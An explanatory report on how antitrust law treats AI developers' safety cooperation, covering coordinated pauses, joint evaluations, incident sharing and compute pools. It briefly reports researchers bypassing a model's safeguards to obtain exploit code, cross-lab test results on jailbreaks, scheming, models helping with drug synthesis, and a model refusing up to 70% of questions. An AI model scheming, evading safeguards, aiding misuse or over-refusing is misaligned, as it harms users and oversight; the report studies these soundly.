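# When AI safety regulators and competition authorities claim jurisdiction over the same conduct

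## Who regulates AI safety, who enforces competition law, and how they can clash

Competition law (also called antitrust law in the US) forbids rival firms from agreeing to compete less. AI safety regulation tries to prevent harm from AI systems, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks and the loss of human control over very capable models. Both can apply when AI developers want to cooperate on safety. Developers might agree to stop or slow the development or release of models under stated conditions (a coordinated pause). They might examine each other's models or share tests and results (joint safety evaluation). They might also pool, lend or allocate computing capacity among themselves (compute sharing).

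A safety regulator, a public body with legal power over the risks of AI systems, may welcome an agreement among AI developers to cooperate on safety. A competition authority, which enforces competition law, may treat the same agreement as a cartel. Hua and Belfield (2021), in *AI & Antitrust*, argue that the two conflict because cooperation is supposed to calm a race in which developers trade safety for speed, while competition law exists to protect rivalry. This was mostly a question for academics until 2026, when Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote that it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, answered that under current law Anthropic's lawyers might have good reason to advise against it.

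### The basic tests

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a US statute from 1890, outlaws "every contract, combination, or conspiracy in restraint of trade". A plaintiff has to show an agreement and a restraint.

Section 1 applies only to agreements, so a developer that shelves a model on its own judgment does not violate it, even under heavy public pressure and even if its rivals shelve theirs in the same week. A court may infer an agreement from parallel conduct together with other evidence, but not from parallel conduct alone.

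Nearly every business contract restrains trade in some sense, so the Supreme Court long ago read the statute to reach only unreasonable restraints. Courts have two main ways of deciding what is unreasonable. Under the per se rule, they condemn certain agreements between competitors, such as price fixing, bid rigging and market division, without considering any justification. Felstead adds agreements to limit output, which the Supreme Court has also treated as ordinarily illegal per se. Everything else falls under the rule of reason. The Congressional Research Service's *Antitrust Law* (2025) explains that under this rule a court looks at the facts of the case to assess how much market power the defendants hold and how the agreement affects competition.

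The choice of test therefore matters a great deal, but a developer that persuades a court to apply the rule of reason must still show that safety counts as a justification. Under that rule, courts weigh an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition, and the Congressional Research Service notes that goals other than economic welfare have little influence on modern antitrust cases.

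The EU counterpart is Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Its first paragraph bans agreements between independent firms that may affect trade between member states and that have as their "object or effect" the restriction of competition, provided the effect is appreciable. According to Hua and Belfield, EU courts and the European Commission have counted gentlemen's agreements and simple understandings as agreements. An agreement that the parties never carry out also qualifies. A restriction "by object" is one so plainly harmful that the authority need not prove any effect on the market. Such restrictions include output limits, payments to a competitor to delay a launch, and exchanges of information that make a rival's behaviour easier to predict. For other agreements, the authority has to study the effects.

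The third paragraph of Article 101 contains an exception, with four conditions that the parties must all meet:

1. The agreement improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
2. Consumers get a fair share of the benefit.
3. The agreement imposes only those restrictions that are indispensable to these aims.
4. The parties gain no chance to eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products concerned.

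The firms bear the burden of proof and must explain, for instance, why they could not have achieved the same benefit by acting alone. Hua and Belfield compare the exception to the rule of reason. The two are similar, but the EU text is more open in two respects. First, even a restriction by object can in theory qualify, though the argument is hard to win in practice, whereas the US per se rule leaves no room for it. Second, the phrase "technical progress" gives firms a textual basis for arguing that safety counts as a benefit. Hua and Belfield assume that safety improvements can be weighed against higher prices or lower output. That may be right, but the second condition concerns consumers, and averting a catastrophe benefits everyone, including people who never bought the product.

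Chapter I of the UK's Competition Act 1998 contains a prohibition modelled on Article 101(1), and section 9 exempts agreements that meet the same four conditions.

### Who can bring a competition case

Two federal agencies share the work in the US, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Antitrust Division of the Justice Department. They consult before either opens an investigation. A few industries, among them telecommunications and banking, belong to the Justice Department alone; AI is not on the list that the FTC gives in its guide to the enforcers. The main claimants and their powers are these:

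| Who | Law | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| FTC | FTC Act, which covers all Sherman Act violations | Issue cease-and-desist orders after an administrative trial; seek injunctions in court |
| Justice Department | Sherman Act | Bring civil suits; prosecute crimes |
| State attorneys general | Federal antitrust law on behalf of residents; their own state's antitrust law | Seek damages and injunctions |
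| Private parties in the US | Sherman and Clayton Acts; state law | Seek triple damages and injunctions |
| European Commission | Article 101 | Order firms to stop; fine them up to 10% of worldwide turnover |
| National authorities in EU states | Article 101 and national law | Order firms to stop; impose fines |
| UK Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) | Competition Act 1998 | Order firms to stop; fine them up to 10% of worldwide turnover |

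According to the FTC's overview of the antitrust statutes, criminal penalties can reach $100 million for a company, or more where the gains or losses were larger, and ten years in prison for an individual, but prosecutors usually reserve criminal charges for intentional and clear violations. For an AI developer with a public safety rationale, civil suits are a more likely risk, and most civil antitrust suits in the US come from private businesses and individuals.

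A federal promise not to sue therefore protects a firm less than it seems to. In a business review letter, the Justice Department can tell a firm whether it intends to challenge conduct that the firm proposes, but the letter covers only the department's own intentions. If the department told five developers that it had no objection to a six-month pause, a state attorney general could still sue them, and so could any subscriber who claimed to have paid for a worse product. Felstead notes in passing that state attorneys general "are not bound by federal enforcement discretion", but this may be the most important practical fact in this area of law. Private plaintiffs are not bound by that discretion either. By September 2026, four consumers had already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged slowdown agreement, as Stan reported in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act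 lawsuit* (2026). Only legislation could prevent both the states and private plaintiffs from suing.

Private claims also follow competition decisions in Europe, sometimes for far more than any fine imposed. Hua and Belfield cite a British claim for £14 billion against Mastercard on behalf of 46 million consumers, which followed a Commission decision that imposed no fine.

### Who holds safety powers in December 2026

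The EU has the clearest safety regulator, the AI Office, part of the European Commission. Under the AI Act of 2024, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission, acting through the AI Office, has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, and require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

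The Commission is also the EU's chief competition authority. A dispute between its AI and competition functions would therefore begin inside one institution, although national competition authorities and courts also apply Article 101. According to Pinsent Masons' *International AI competition statement signals joint commitment by antitrust enforcers*, the AI Act requires the national bodies that police AI products to pass on to competition authorities any information of potential interest to them.

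The UK has no AI safety regulator. Its AI Security Institute tests models, often before release, and publishes research, but it cannot order a developer to do anything.

In the US, no federal agency licenses AI models, but three states have laws on frontier developers, the firms that build the most capable systems. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, with a 72-hour reporting deadline and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to the trade news outlet The Paypers (*New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). Illinois's SB 315 also starts in 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster called it the first state law to require annual independent audits, which begin in 2028 (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026).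 These duties to publish, report and submit to audit do not amount to licensing. California's attorney general enforces both SB 53 and the state's antitrust statute.

At the federal level, testing is voluntary. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department, examines models before release. Anthropic and OpenAI have participated since 2024, according to the James Madison Institute, a think tank. An executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told several departments to design a framework through which developers could give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing. A commentary in Just Security argued that the president would have needed authority from an existing or new statute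 to create such a requirement.

### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June 2026

Ten days later the government took two models off the market anyway. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. It released Fable to the public with strong safeguards and gave Mythos, which had fewer, to a small group of organisations for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon then found a way round Fable's safeguards that led the model to identify several software flaws and, for one of them, to write code showing how to exploit it.

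The two sides disagree about how serious this was. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead official on AI, said that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or pull the model and that Anthropic refused, according to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). Anthropic called the finding narrow. After the dispute, its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several weaker models, including some from other companies, could find the same flaws.

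On the evening of 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter under export-control law. It required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own staff, could use Mythos or Fable from anywhere in the world. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off every user. On 26 June the department allowed selected organisations to use Mythos again. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that these included more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. The controls ended on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

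The legal basis was new and shaky. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds in the letter: a power over emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The Commerce Department had never treated a model itself as a controlled item. In published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it said that remote access to software is not an export, and Congress was still considering a bill to change that. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog also raised doubts, because the letter named the two models as a whole rather than any particular dangerous output. Rozenshtein found the authority plausible on its face but the letter "standardless", and wanted Congress to write a proper framework. Anthropic also wanted a statute, and its *Statement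 on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) accepted that government should be able to block unsafe deployments, through a transparent process grounded in technical facts. A customer with employees in Canada sued to have the directive set aside.

For competition law, the aftermath matters more than the letter, which was a command to one company and so involved no agreement between rivals. On 26 June, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. This too was a single firm responding to its government. Meanwhile, Anthropic began to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks (techniques that bypass a model's safeguards), together with rules on how developers should respond to them. Its partners in the draft included Amazon, Microsoft and Google, so this was cooperation among competitors, and no statute requires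 it.

The framework that the June order called for has settled little. The administration reportedly finished it in early August and kept it secret. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) describes it as based on voluntary cooperation and excluding open models. Allen's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) explains that Protect Democracy, a campaign group, sued to obtain documents about it. Adam Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) noted in October that even the range of models covered was still unclear. His earlier paper for the Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, argues that the June letter in effect turned a voluntary scheme into a licence, because every developer now knows what may happen if it refuses. The argument about pressure is persuasive, but a developer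 that cites such pressure in an antitrust case could show the court only a request, not an order.

### Three ways the authorities can clash

That difference between a request and an order separates the kinds of conflict that can arise.

One way the authorities could clash is by issuing conflicting commands, where one requires what the other forbids. For example, the AI Office might order three developers to sign a common pause agreement, and a national competition authority might then fine them for signing it. This could hardly happen under present law, because the Commission can order a developer to withdraw a model, but the AI Act does not empower it to make rivals contract with one another. Felstead argues that if a statute did compel a pause, compliance would plainly not be a conspiracy. EU courts reach a similar result, because they apply Article 101 only to conduct that firms choose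 on their own initiative. But if a regulator ordered a pause and left the developers to settle its terms privately, those terms would be the developers' own choice and would not be protected.

Another is double punishment. Two developers might agree not to run an expensive safety test that the AI Act requires. The Commission could fine each of them for skipping the test, and a competition authority could fine them both for the agreement. EU law allows this. In *bpost* (2022), a case about a Belgian postal company, the EU's Court of Justice accepted that a sector regulator and a competition authority may both punish the same facts if the rules are clear, the authorities coordinate and the total penalty is proportionate. Something similar could happen in California, where the attorney general could sue over one agreement under both statutes. Double punishment matters to firms, but the authorities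 both want the conduct to stop.

The remaining kind of conflict, in which one authority encourages or permits what another forbids, is the live one in the US. A federal safety body might urge developers to share the results of dangerous-capability tests and withhold any model that fails, and a state attorney general could then call the withholding an agreement to limit output. CAISI has no power to exempt anyone from antitrust law. The June order does not help either, because it provides that nothing in it impairs the legal authority of any other department or agency, so the antitrust enforcers keep the authority they had.

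The executive branch also has no single view of what to encourage. AI companies asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown, and Law360 reported the response under the headline *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, had already questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for more safety rules and antitrust exemptions at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Even if Washington granted the exemption, it would cover only US law. Article 101 applies to foreign developers that have customers in the EU, and neither Congress nor the Justice Department can waive it.

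## How pauses, joint safety tests and shared compute look to each authority

A competition authority would treat two developers that swap test results very differently from two that agree to hold back their next models, even though both pairs could call what they do safety cooperation. Much depends on the exact terms. The coordinated pause is the hardest case, and the one for which researchers have worked out a detailed design.

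### Coordinated pauses

A safety regulator would want a pause to cover every leading developer. If one company stops alone, its rivals overtake it, and the least careful of them may take the lead. Anthropic has made this argument, and Felstead reports that it wants well-resourced developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions. Each would be able to verify that the others had stopped, and there would be settled rules on what starts and ends the pause and who decides. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, published an open letter asking all developers to pause training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no developer paused. Felstead says this was because none could be confident that the others would follow.

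A competition authority would see direct rivals agreeing on when to bring products to market. The more developers join, the worse this looks, because customers have fewer other suppliers to choose from.

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed the most developed scheme in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, sets out its five steps:

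1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails, its developer stops training and fine-tuning it. The developer also pauses work on similar models, does not release them, and publishes no related research.
3. Other developers receive notice of the failure. They too pause the development and release of similar models and hold back related research.
4. During the pause, the developers analyse the capability and put precautions in place.
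5. They resume work only once they reach certain safety thresholds.

Suppose developer A's new model turns out to give a novice usable help with a biological weapon. A stops work, which is its own decision. B and C then stop too, although nobody has found anything wrong with their models. The safety argument is that if A's model has the capability, similar models at B and C probably have it or soon will. But the competition problem also begins when B and C stop, because a test result at A now makes B's customers wait longer for a product.

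Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme, which differ in what binds the developers. In the loosest, voluntary pausing, developers promise nothing, and the scheme relies on public pressure to make them pause. Felstead sees little legal risk in this version because there is no agreement. There may be little safety benefit either, for the reasons Anthropic gives.

Companies that pause separately could also be accused of agreeing to pause. If three rivals responded to Anthropic's conditional offer by publicly promising to do the same, and all four then stopped in the same week, a plaintiff would argue that the exchange of statements was the agreement. Asking the government to impose a slowdown is legally safer. Even the consumers suing over the alleged slowdown pact say they do not object to the companies lobbying for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic,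 OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

In its charter, OpenAI commits to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Felstead points out that OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but it could hardly assist a rival without the rival's consent, which would create an agreement. The charter does not define how careful or how close the other project must be, so the question may never arise.

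In the second version, the developers contract with one another to commission a third party to run the tests, to notify each other of failures, and to pause. Felstead sees a considerable risk that a court would treat this as an agreement to limit output and condemn it per se. The Supreme Court declined to apply the per se rule in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), a case about televised college football, because teams cannot produce a league without agreeing on some rules. AI developers would have trouble borrowing that argument, since each of them can build and sell a model without the others. They might do better to argue that courts have no experience of safety pauses, which Felstead mentions as another reason for judges to hesitate before applying the rule. Even then, they would have to persuade the court that safety counts as a justification.

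The third version replaces the contract between rivals with a shared auditor. Each developer signs separately with the same outside body, which tests everyone's models and tells each developer when to pause. Felstead considers this easier to defend, especially if the auditor is independent and applies objective tests that leave it no discretion. But each developer still promises to pause when someone else's model fails, so one firm's failed test restricts its rivals' output.

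A narrower promise would help more than a better auditor. If each developer promised to pause only when its own model failed, no firm's output would depend on a rival's result. The scheme would lose its third step but perhaps not much of its value, because a similar model at B should also fail if the auditor gives everyone the same tests. The developers would still have to agree on the tests and thresholds, but that agreement would look more like a technical standard than a limit on output, provided they did not set the thresholds to keep products off the market.

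The fourth version is a legal requirement to pause, which removes the antitrust problem but needs a legislature to act. The EU's AI Office comes closest to having the power to order a pause, but taking a model off the market does not stop its developer from training the next one.

Developers cannot easily design a private pause to avoid this problem. Felstead observes that the features that might make a pause work, namely commitment, notice, verification and consequences for defection, also establish that an agreement exists and what its terms are. Plaintiffs in cartel cases often struggle to show that rivals who behaved alike had agreed to do so. Here they would have the written commitment, the notices of failed tests (which are messages between rivals about output) and the records of each developer checking on the others. Cartels and pauses both need these features because each member gains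 by cheating while the rest keep their word. Lawyers could advise the developers to drop the penalties or make the commitment vaguer, but then nobody would trust the pause.

European law poses a similar difficulty for a different reason. A pause does little for safety if it leaves out a major developer, but if all the major developers join, they could then be able to eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products concerned, which would rule out the exception in Article 101(3). A short pause would have the best chance of qualifying if it applied only to the next generation of models and the developers kept competing with their existing ones.

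### Joint safety evaluations

Developers tend to test for the failures they already expect. A safety regulator would therefore like rivals to examine each other's models, since outsiders bring different tests and have no reason to be lenient.

OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's publicly released models in the early summer of 2025, a date given in eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other's AI*. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI used the public developer interface, and both companies relaxed some external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests.

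OpenAI (2025) published its findings on Claude in four areas:

- *Conflicting instructions.* A chatbot receives standing instructions from the business that deploys it, and users sometimes try to override them. The Claude models resisted this slightly better than o3 and clearly better than OpenAI's other models.
- *Jailbreaks.* Claude did less well than o3 and o4-mini overall, though in one scenario it matched o3 once OpenAI had corrected for errors by the automatic grader.
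- *False statements.* Claude declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions, and its accuracy was still low when it did answer. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused less often and made up more. The models could not browse the web in this test.
- *Scheming*, meaning deceptive or underhand behaviour in pursuit of a goal. Sonnet 4 and o3 had the lowest rates. Opus 4 did worse with its step-by-step reasoning switched on than with it off.

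Anthropic found weaknesses but no serious misalignment when it tested OpenAI's models, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). The o3 model was the most robust. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini more readily helped with misuse and gave detailed instructions for making drugs.

OpenAI warned against exact comparisons because each company knew its own models better and had designed its tests around them. The exercise was still useful because Anthropic's tests largely confirmed what OpenAI was already working on and covered situations that OpenAI did not prioritise, such as those in which a model might act as a whistleblower.

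A competition authority would find little to object to in this mutual testing, because the companies examined products already on sale, published their findings, and made no promise about what either would release or charge. Felstead (2025) judges that testing of this kind is unlikely to raise serious antitrust concerns, and that a court would probably uphold most such projects under the rule of reason. A US statute on joint research may offer some further protection.

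The drawback is that tests on public models come late. A safety regulator would rather have the results before release, while the developer can still change the model or shelve it. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests that fear of scrutiny may have led the two companies to test only released models. Ordinary commercial secrecy would explain the choice just as well.

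A rival can learn a good deal from access to an unreleased model. The request to test it is a sign that a launch is near. A few days of use show how capable the model is, and its speed gives some idea of its running costs, and so of what its owner could charge. Its strengths also hint at which customers the owner wants. A rival that learns it is six months ahead can keep its prices up and delay its own launch, without any contact between the sales departments. It could also discover that it is behind and rush out a half-tested model, which is bad for safety too. In the longer paper, Felstead notes the problem briefly and warns that exchanging release dates or pricing plans can soften competition without any formal agreement. In the EU, such an exchange may count as a restriction by object.

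Several precautions would reduce the risk. The tester could keep its evaluators apart from the staff who plan products and prices. The developers could exchange test questions instead of models, and each could run the other's tests on its own machines and return the scores, though each would have to trust the other's reporting. Or both could give their models to a public body, such as CAISI in the US or the AI Security Institute in the UK, and rivals would see only a summary. None of these precautions helps if the two companies then decide together whether to release the model, because that amounts to a pause agreement.

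### Sharing incidents and threats

A trick that gets past one model's safeguards often works on others. Developers that warn each other can block it before attackers try it on other models, so a safety regulator would want them to share warnings within hours.

The main channel is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit. Its director, Meserole (2026), told a US congressional subcommittee that it has six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All the members signed an agreement on sharing information in March 2025. The Forum had spent the previous year defining its scope with the companies' technical experts and lawyers, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The agreement covers three categories, which the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists with examples:

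- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks and data poisoning (planting harmful material in the data from which a model learns);
- threats, such as the identity of likely attackers, their methods, and technical signs of an attack;
- capabilities of concern, such as help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and the ability of a model to act autonomously.

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, its members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols by February 2026. Felstead (2025) noted that very few details of the mechanism were public. This matters for competition law because outsiders cannot check how much commercial information is shared along with the warnings. In a brief published in May, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) called for clearer frameworks and protections for sharing. It also described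 a second channel, in which a developer privately briefs a government agency about a new capability or early test results. Competition authorities have less reason to worry about this channel, as long as the agency does not pass the information on to rivals.

The three categories do not carry equal risk. A competitor can learn almost nothing about what a company will sell next month from a jailbreak or a list of accounts that attackers use. Sharing information about capabilities of concern is riskier. A safety regulator would want other developers to know that a company's next model can write working exploits for common software, but that is also news about an unreleased product. Felstead counts future prices, product strategies and customer-specific data as competitively sensitive, and a carelessly written incident report can easily contain all three. It might name the customer that suffered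 the attack, or mention that the fix will delay a launch until March.

Other developers need to know what the attack looks like and how to stop it, but usually not who was paying for the service or when the next version comes out. Sending reports through an intermediary that removes such commercial details, and keeping the reports within security teams, would remove most of the legal risk. Warnings about capabilities are harder to handle, because the capability that others need to know about may itself be commercially sensitive.

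### Compute sharing

Felstead's longer paper describes a pool of computing capacity for safety work. The pool would let developers test more intensively, give smaller companies a chance to take part, and keep safety teams from losing out when chips are scarce. A safety regulator might also find it useful for verifying a pause, because if one operator held the chips, it could see how much each developer was using.

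The competition problems depend on how much of the developers' ordinary business the pool covers. Joint buying gives members more bargaining power over chip makers and cloud companies. The members may eventually pass lower prices on to customers, but a large enough group can also tie up the supply and leave none for smaller rivals.

*Common costs* are a subtler problem because they may lead competitors to charge similar prices without any agreement on price. If computing makes up 60% of the cost of running a chatbot, and two developers pay the same pooled rate for it, neither has much room to undercut the other, and each can work out roughly what the other must charge.

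Capacity allocation is the most serious competition concern. A developer's chips limit how large a model it can train and how many users it can serve. A committee of rivals that divides up the chips therefore also decides how much each member can produce, which a competition authority would recognise as an output limit. Bookings are also a problem because they disclose training plans. If one member requests 50,000 chips from March to June, the others learn that a large training run is coming and roughly when a product might follow.

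These concerns are behind a lawsuit over computing supply that has nothing to do with safety. In October 2025, Samuel Bryant and ten other current and former ChatGPT subscribers sued Microsoft in a federal court in California. Their *Class Action Complaint* (2025) alleges that an early agreement required OpenAI to use only Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft sells its own AI assistant, Copilot, so the contract allegedly let it ration a competitor's access to chips. The subscribers say that Microsoft did so, and that they got a slower and worse product for their money as a result. They seek damages and an injunction.

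Their main evidence comes from June 2025, when Microsoft let OpenAI buy capacity from Google. According to the complaint, OpenAI immediately cut its prices for tokens (the units of text software developers pay for) by 80%, and new image features and stronger models followed. The plaintiffs call this a natural experiment. It is suggestive, but the extra chips were not OpenAI's only reason to cut prices. By the plaintiffs' own account, a price war had been under way since early that year, after the Chinese developer DeepSeek entered the market. The plaintiffs also bought subscriptions rather than tokens. Subscribers paid about $20 a month in both 2023 and October 2025, so most of the plaintiffs' loss must be in the quality of the service.

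At a hearing in April 2026, Microsoft called the subscribers' injury indirect and speculative, and argued that the dispute belonged in private arbitration if the judge did not dismiss it (Miller, 2026, *Microsoft wants ChatGPT subscribers' US claims sent to arbitration or dismissed*). By late September, the judge had refused to send the case to arbitration but had dismissed the proposed class's antitrust claim, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*.

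Developers that want to pool their chips can take little reassurance from the ruling. It comes from a trial court, so it does not bind other judges. It also concerns a supplier's exclusive contract with one customer, whereas rivals in a pool would agree among themselves how to divide capacity, which is closer to a classic cartel. Under the safest design, an operator would lend chips only for safety tests, in amounts too small to affect what anyone can sell, and would keep each borrower's bookings secret.

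### The forms ranked by legal risk

Any of these arrangements can become a cartel if the developers also agree to fix prices or divide customers. Felstead's 2025 paper gives the example of two companies that agree not to sell their safest models below a certain price, so that they can keep funding safety research. In the paper's other example, one company takes business customers and the other takes consumers, to avoid duplicating effort. US courts would probably find both deals illegal per se, even if the companies' motives were sincere.

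The ranking below assumes that the developers have avoided such terms. The order of the four kinds of pause follows Felstead. The other forms are ranked by judgement, based on how much each one affects what rivals sell or what they know about each other's plans.

| Form of cooperation | Legal risk | The fact that decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Pause by contract between developers | Very high | Rivals promise one another to hold back products |
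| Pause through a shared auditor | High | Whether one developer's failed test stops another developer's work |
| Compute pool for ordinary training and sales | High | Whether rivals decide how much capacity each of them gets |
| Joint tests of unreleased models | Medium | Whether staff who plan products and prices learn what the testers learn |
| Sharing of incidents and threats | Low to medium | Whether the reports reveal launches, prices or customers |
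| Compute lent only for safety tests | Low | Whether the loan affects what anyone can sell, or reveals training plans |
| Joint tests of released models | Low | Whether the developers go on to make a joint decision about releases |
| Voluntary pause | Low | Whether each developer really decided alone |
| Pause required by statute | Very low | Whether the statute sets the terms or leaves them to the developers |

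## The case for full competition enforcement with no exemption

Congress could exempt even the riskiest of these arrangements from US antitrust law by statute. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. People who rarely agree about AI want the government to refuse such requests and enforce competition law in full.

### Who opposes an exemption

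Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chair, spoke at Georgetown University on 15 September, three days after Amodei published his request. He said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek an antitrust exemption while they lobby for new regulation, as Godoy reported in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (2026). He said such companies want "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". Ferguson called this his personal opinion, did not name Anthropic, and noted that President Trump would set federal AI policy. His remarks therefore do not commit the FTC, but they were the first public sign of how the administration saw the request.

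Two Republican senators went further on the same day. Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would consent to exempting three or four of the most powerful companies in history "so that they can, what, collude together?" Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, accused AI executives of using warnings of disaster to "lock in our monopoly status". He added that they should stop if they were about to destroy the world. Both quotations come from a Politico item that Mark reposted in *Smackdown for AI companies seeking ‘antitrust exemption’* (2026).

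The administration's "moat-digging" charge, which Law360 reported, followed in October. In business slang, a moat is whatever keeps competitors away from a profitable company. The charge is in tension with Trump's own response in September, when he asked why industry leaders would want regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy" if strongly implemented. Both complaints can be right only if the leading companies would be protected by weak rules but ruined by strict ones.

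Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor at the FTC, objects to self-policing more generally. On 29 September, AI executives signed a set of voluntary safety commitments at the White House, which Trump called "morally" binding. In response, Khan called self-regulation by big technology companies "a proven failure", according to ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026). She cited social media companies, which had also argued a decade earlier that existing laws did not fit their products and offered to police themselves. Khan was criticising the commitments, but her objection applies more strongly to an exemption, which would let companies police themselves and also remove a law that restrains them.

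### What they want instead

Some of these opponents want little or no AI regulation. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that Congress should "not smother American innovation", as Solender reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026). In a 2025 speech covered by The Dallas Express, Gail Slater, then head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, preferred the "scalpel of antitrust" to the "sledgehammer of regulation". Her reason was that early regulation can entrench companies that can afford to comply and keep out startups that cannot. On this view, antitrust enforcement would largely replace regulation.

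The administration has not consistently favored enforcement either. Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, said in March that the AI market was competitive and that antitrust enforcers should be wary of intervening, according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026). He called it a blessing to have at least five frontier developers that keep overtaking one another. That rivalry is a reason to leave each company alone, but also to worry about any agreement among them to end it.

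In April, Omeed Assefi, the Justice Department's acting antitrust chief, was asked about reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were working together to stop Chinese companies from copying their models. According to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*, he would not discuss the case but said his division monitored such matters in AI. He was open to "creative solutions" as long as they protected the division's core mission.

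Other opponents want binding public rules in place of private agreements. Khan wants Congress to legislate for AI as it did for railroads, medicines and nuclear power. In *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) thinks Trump is foolish to reject regulation but does not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Hawley announced a bill that would make developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes his position as at odds with much of his party.

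Hawley also has a bill with Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, that would have the Department of Energy test advanced AI and evaluate the risk of "adverse AI incidents", which include loss of control and a significant erosion of economic competition. A federal safety programme would then have to treat damage to competition as one of the harms it evaluates, which is almost the opposite of an exemption.

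### The argument

Both camps can accept most of the following argument, though they part over its third premise:

1. Companies that profit from slower competition are poor judges of how much slowing safety requires.
2. An agreement among the leading companies can shut out newcomers.
3. Safety rules that bind an industry should come from lawmakers who answer to voters.
4. Each company is already free to slow down alone.
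5. Therefore, Congress should not exempt agreements among developers to slow down.

### Why developers may choose the wrong slowdown

Suppose a new model costs $3 billion to train and then earns $500 million a month, after running costs, until a rival releases something better. If that takes six months, the developer only breaks even. If all the leading developers agree to stretch the gap between models to nine months, each developer's model earns $4.5 billion, for a profit of $1.5 billion, but customers wait three months longer for a better product.

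The developers in this example would want the agreement even if their models were harmless, so their request for it is weak evidence of danger. They might also choose the most profitable kind of slowdown, which might delay expensive training runs and new releases but let each company keep using its strongest models internally, where they could also cause harm. Roll Call reports that Marius Hobbhahn, who founded the testing group Apollo Research, recommended to senators that the law require evaluations during development and internal use.

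The companies' lobbying offers some support for this suspicion. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic, though bitter rivals, both pressed Washington to require developers behind them, such as Meta and SpaceXAI, to submit models for government review too. They also raised alarms about Chinese open-source models. Palazzolo and Efrati, in *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Quietly Teaming Up in Washington*, attribute this to self-preservation. But a developer that cared only about safety would ask for the same thing, since a review that skips some capable models leaves a gap. The suspicion would be weaker if a leading developer lobbied for a rule that burdened it more than its rivals, and stronger if one fought a safety rule that would have helped newcomers.

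The companies' self-interest is a good reason not to let them decide how long a slowdown should last or what should end it. But people with something to gain are sometimes right, so self-interest is no reason to think the danger is small.

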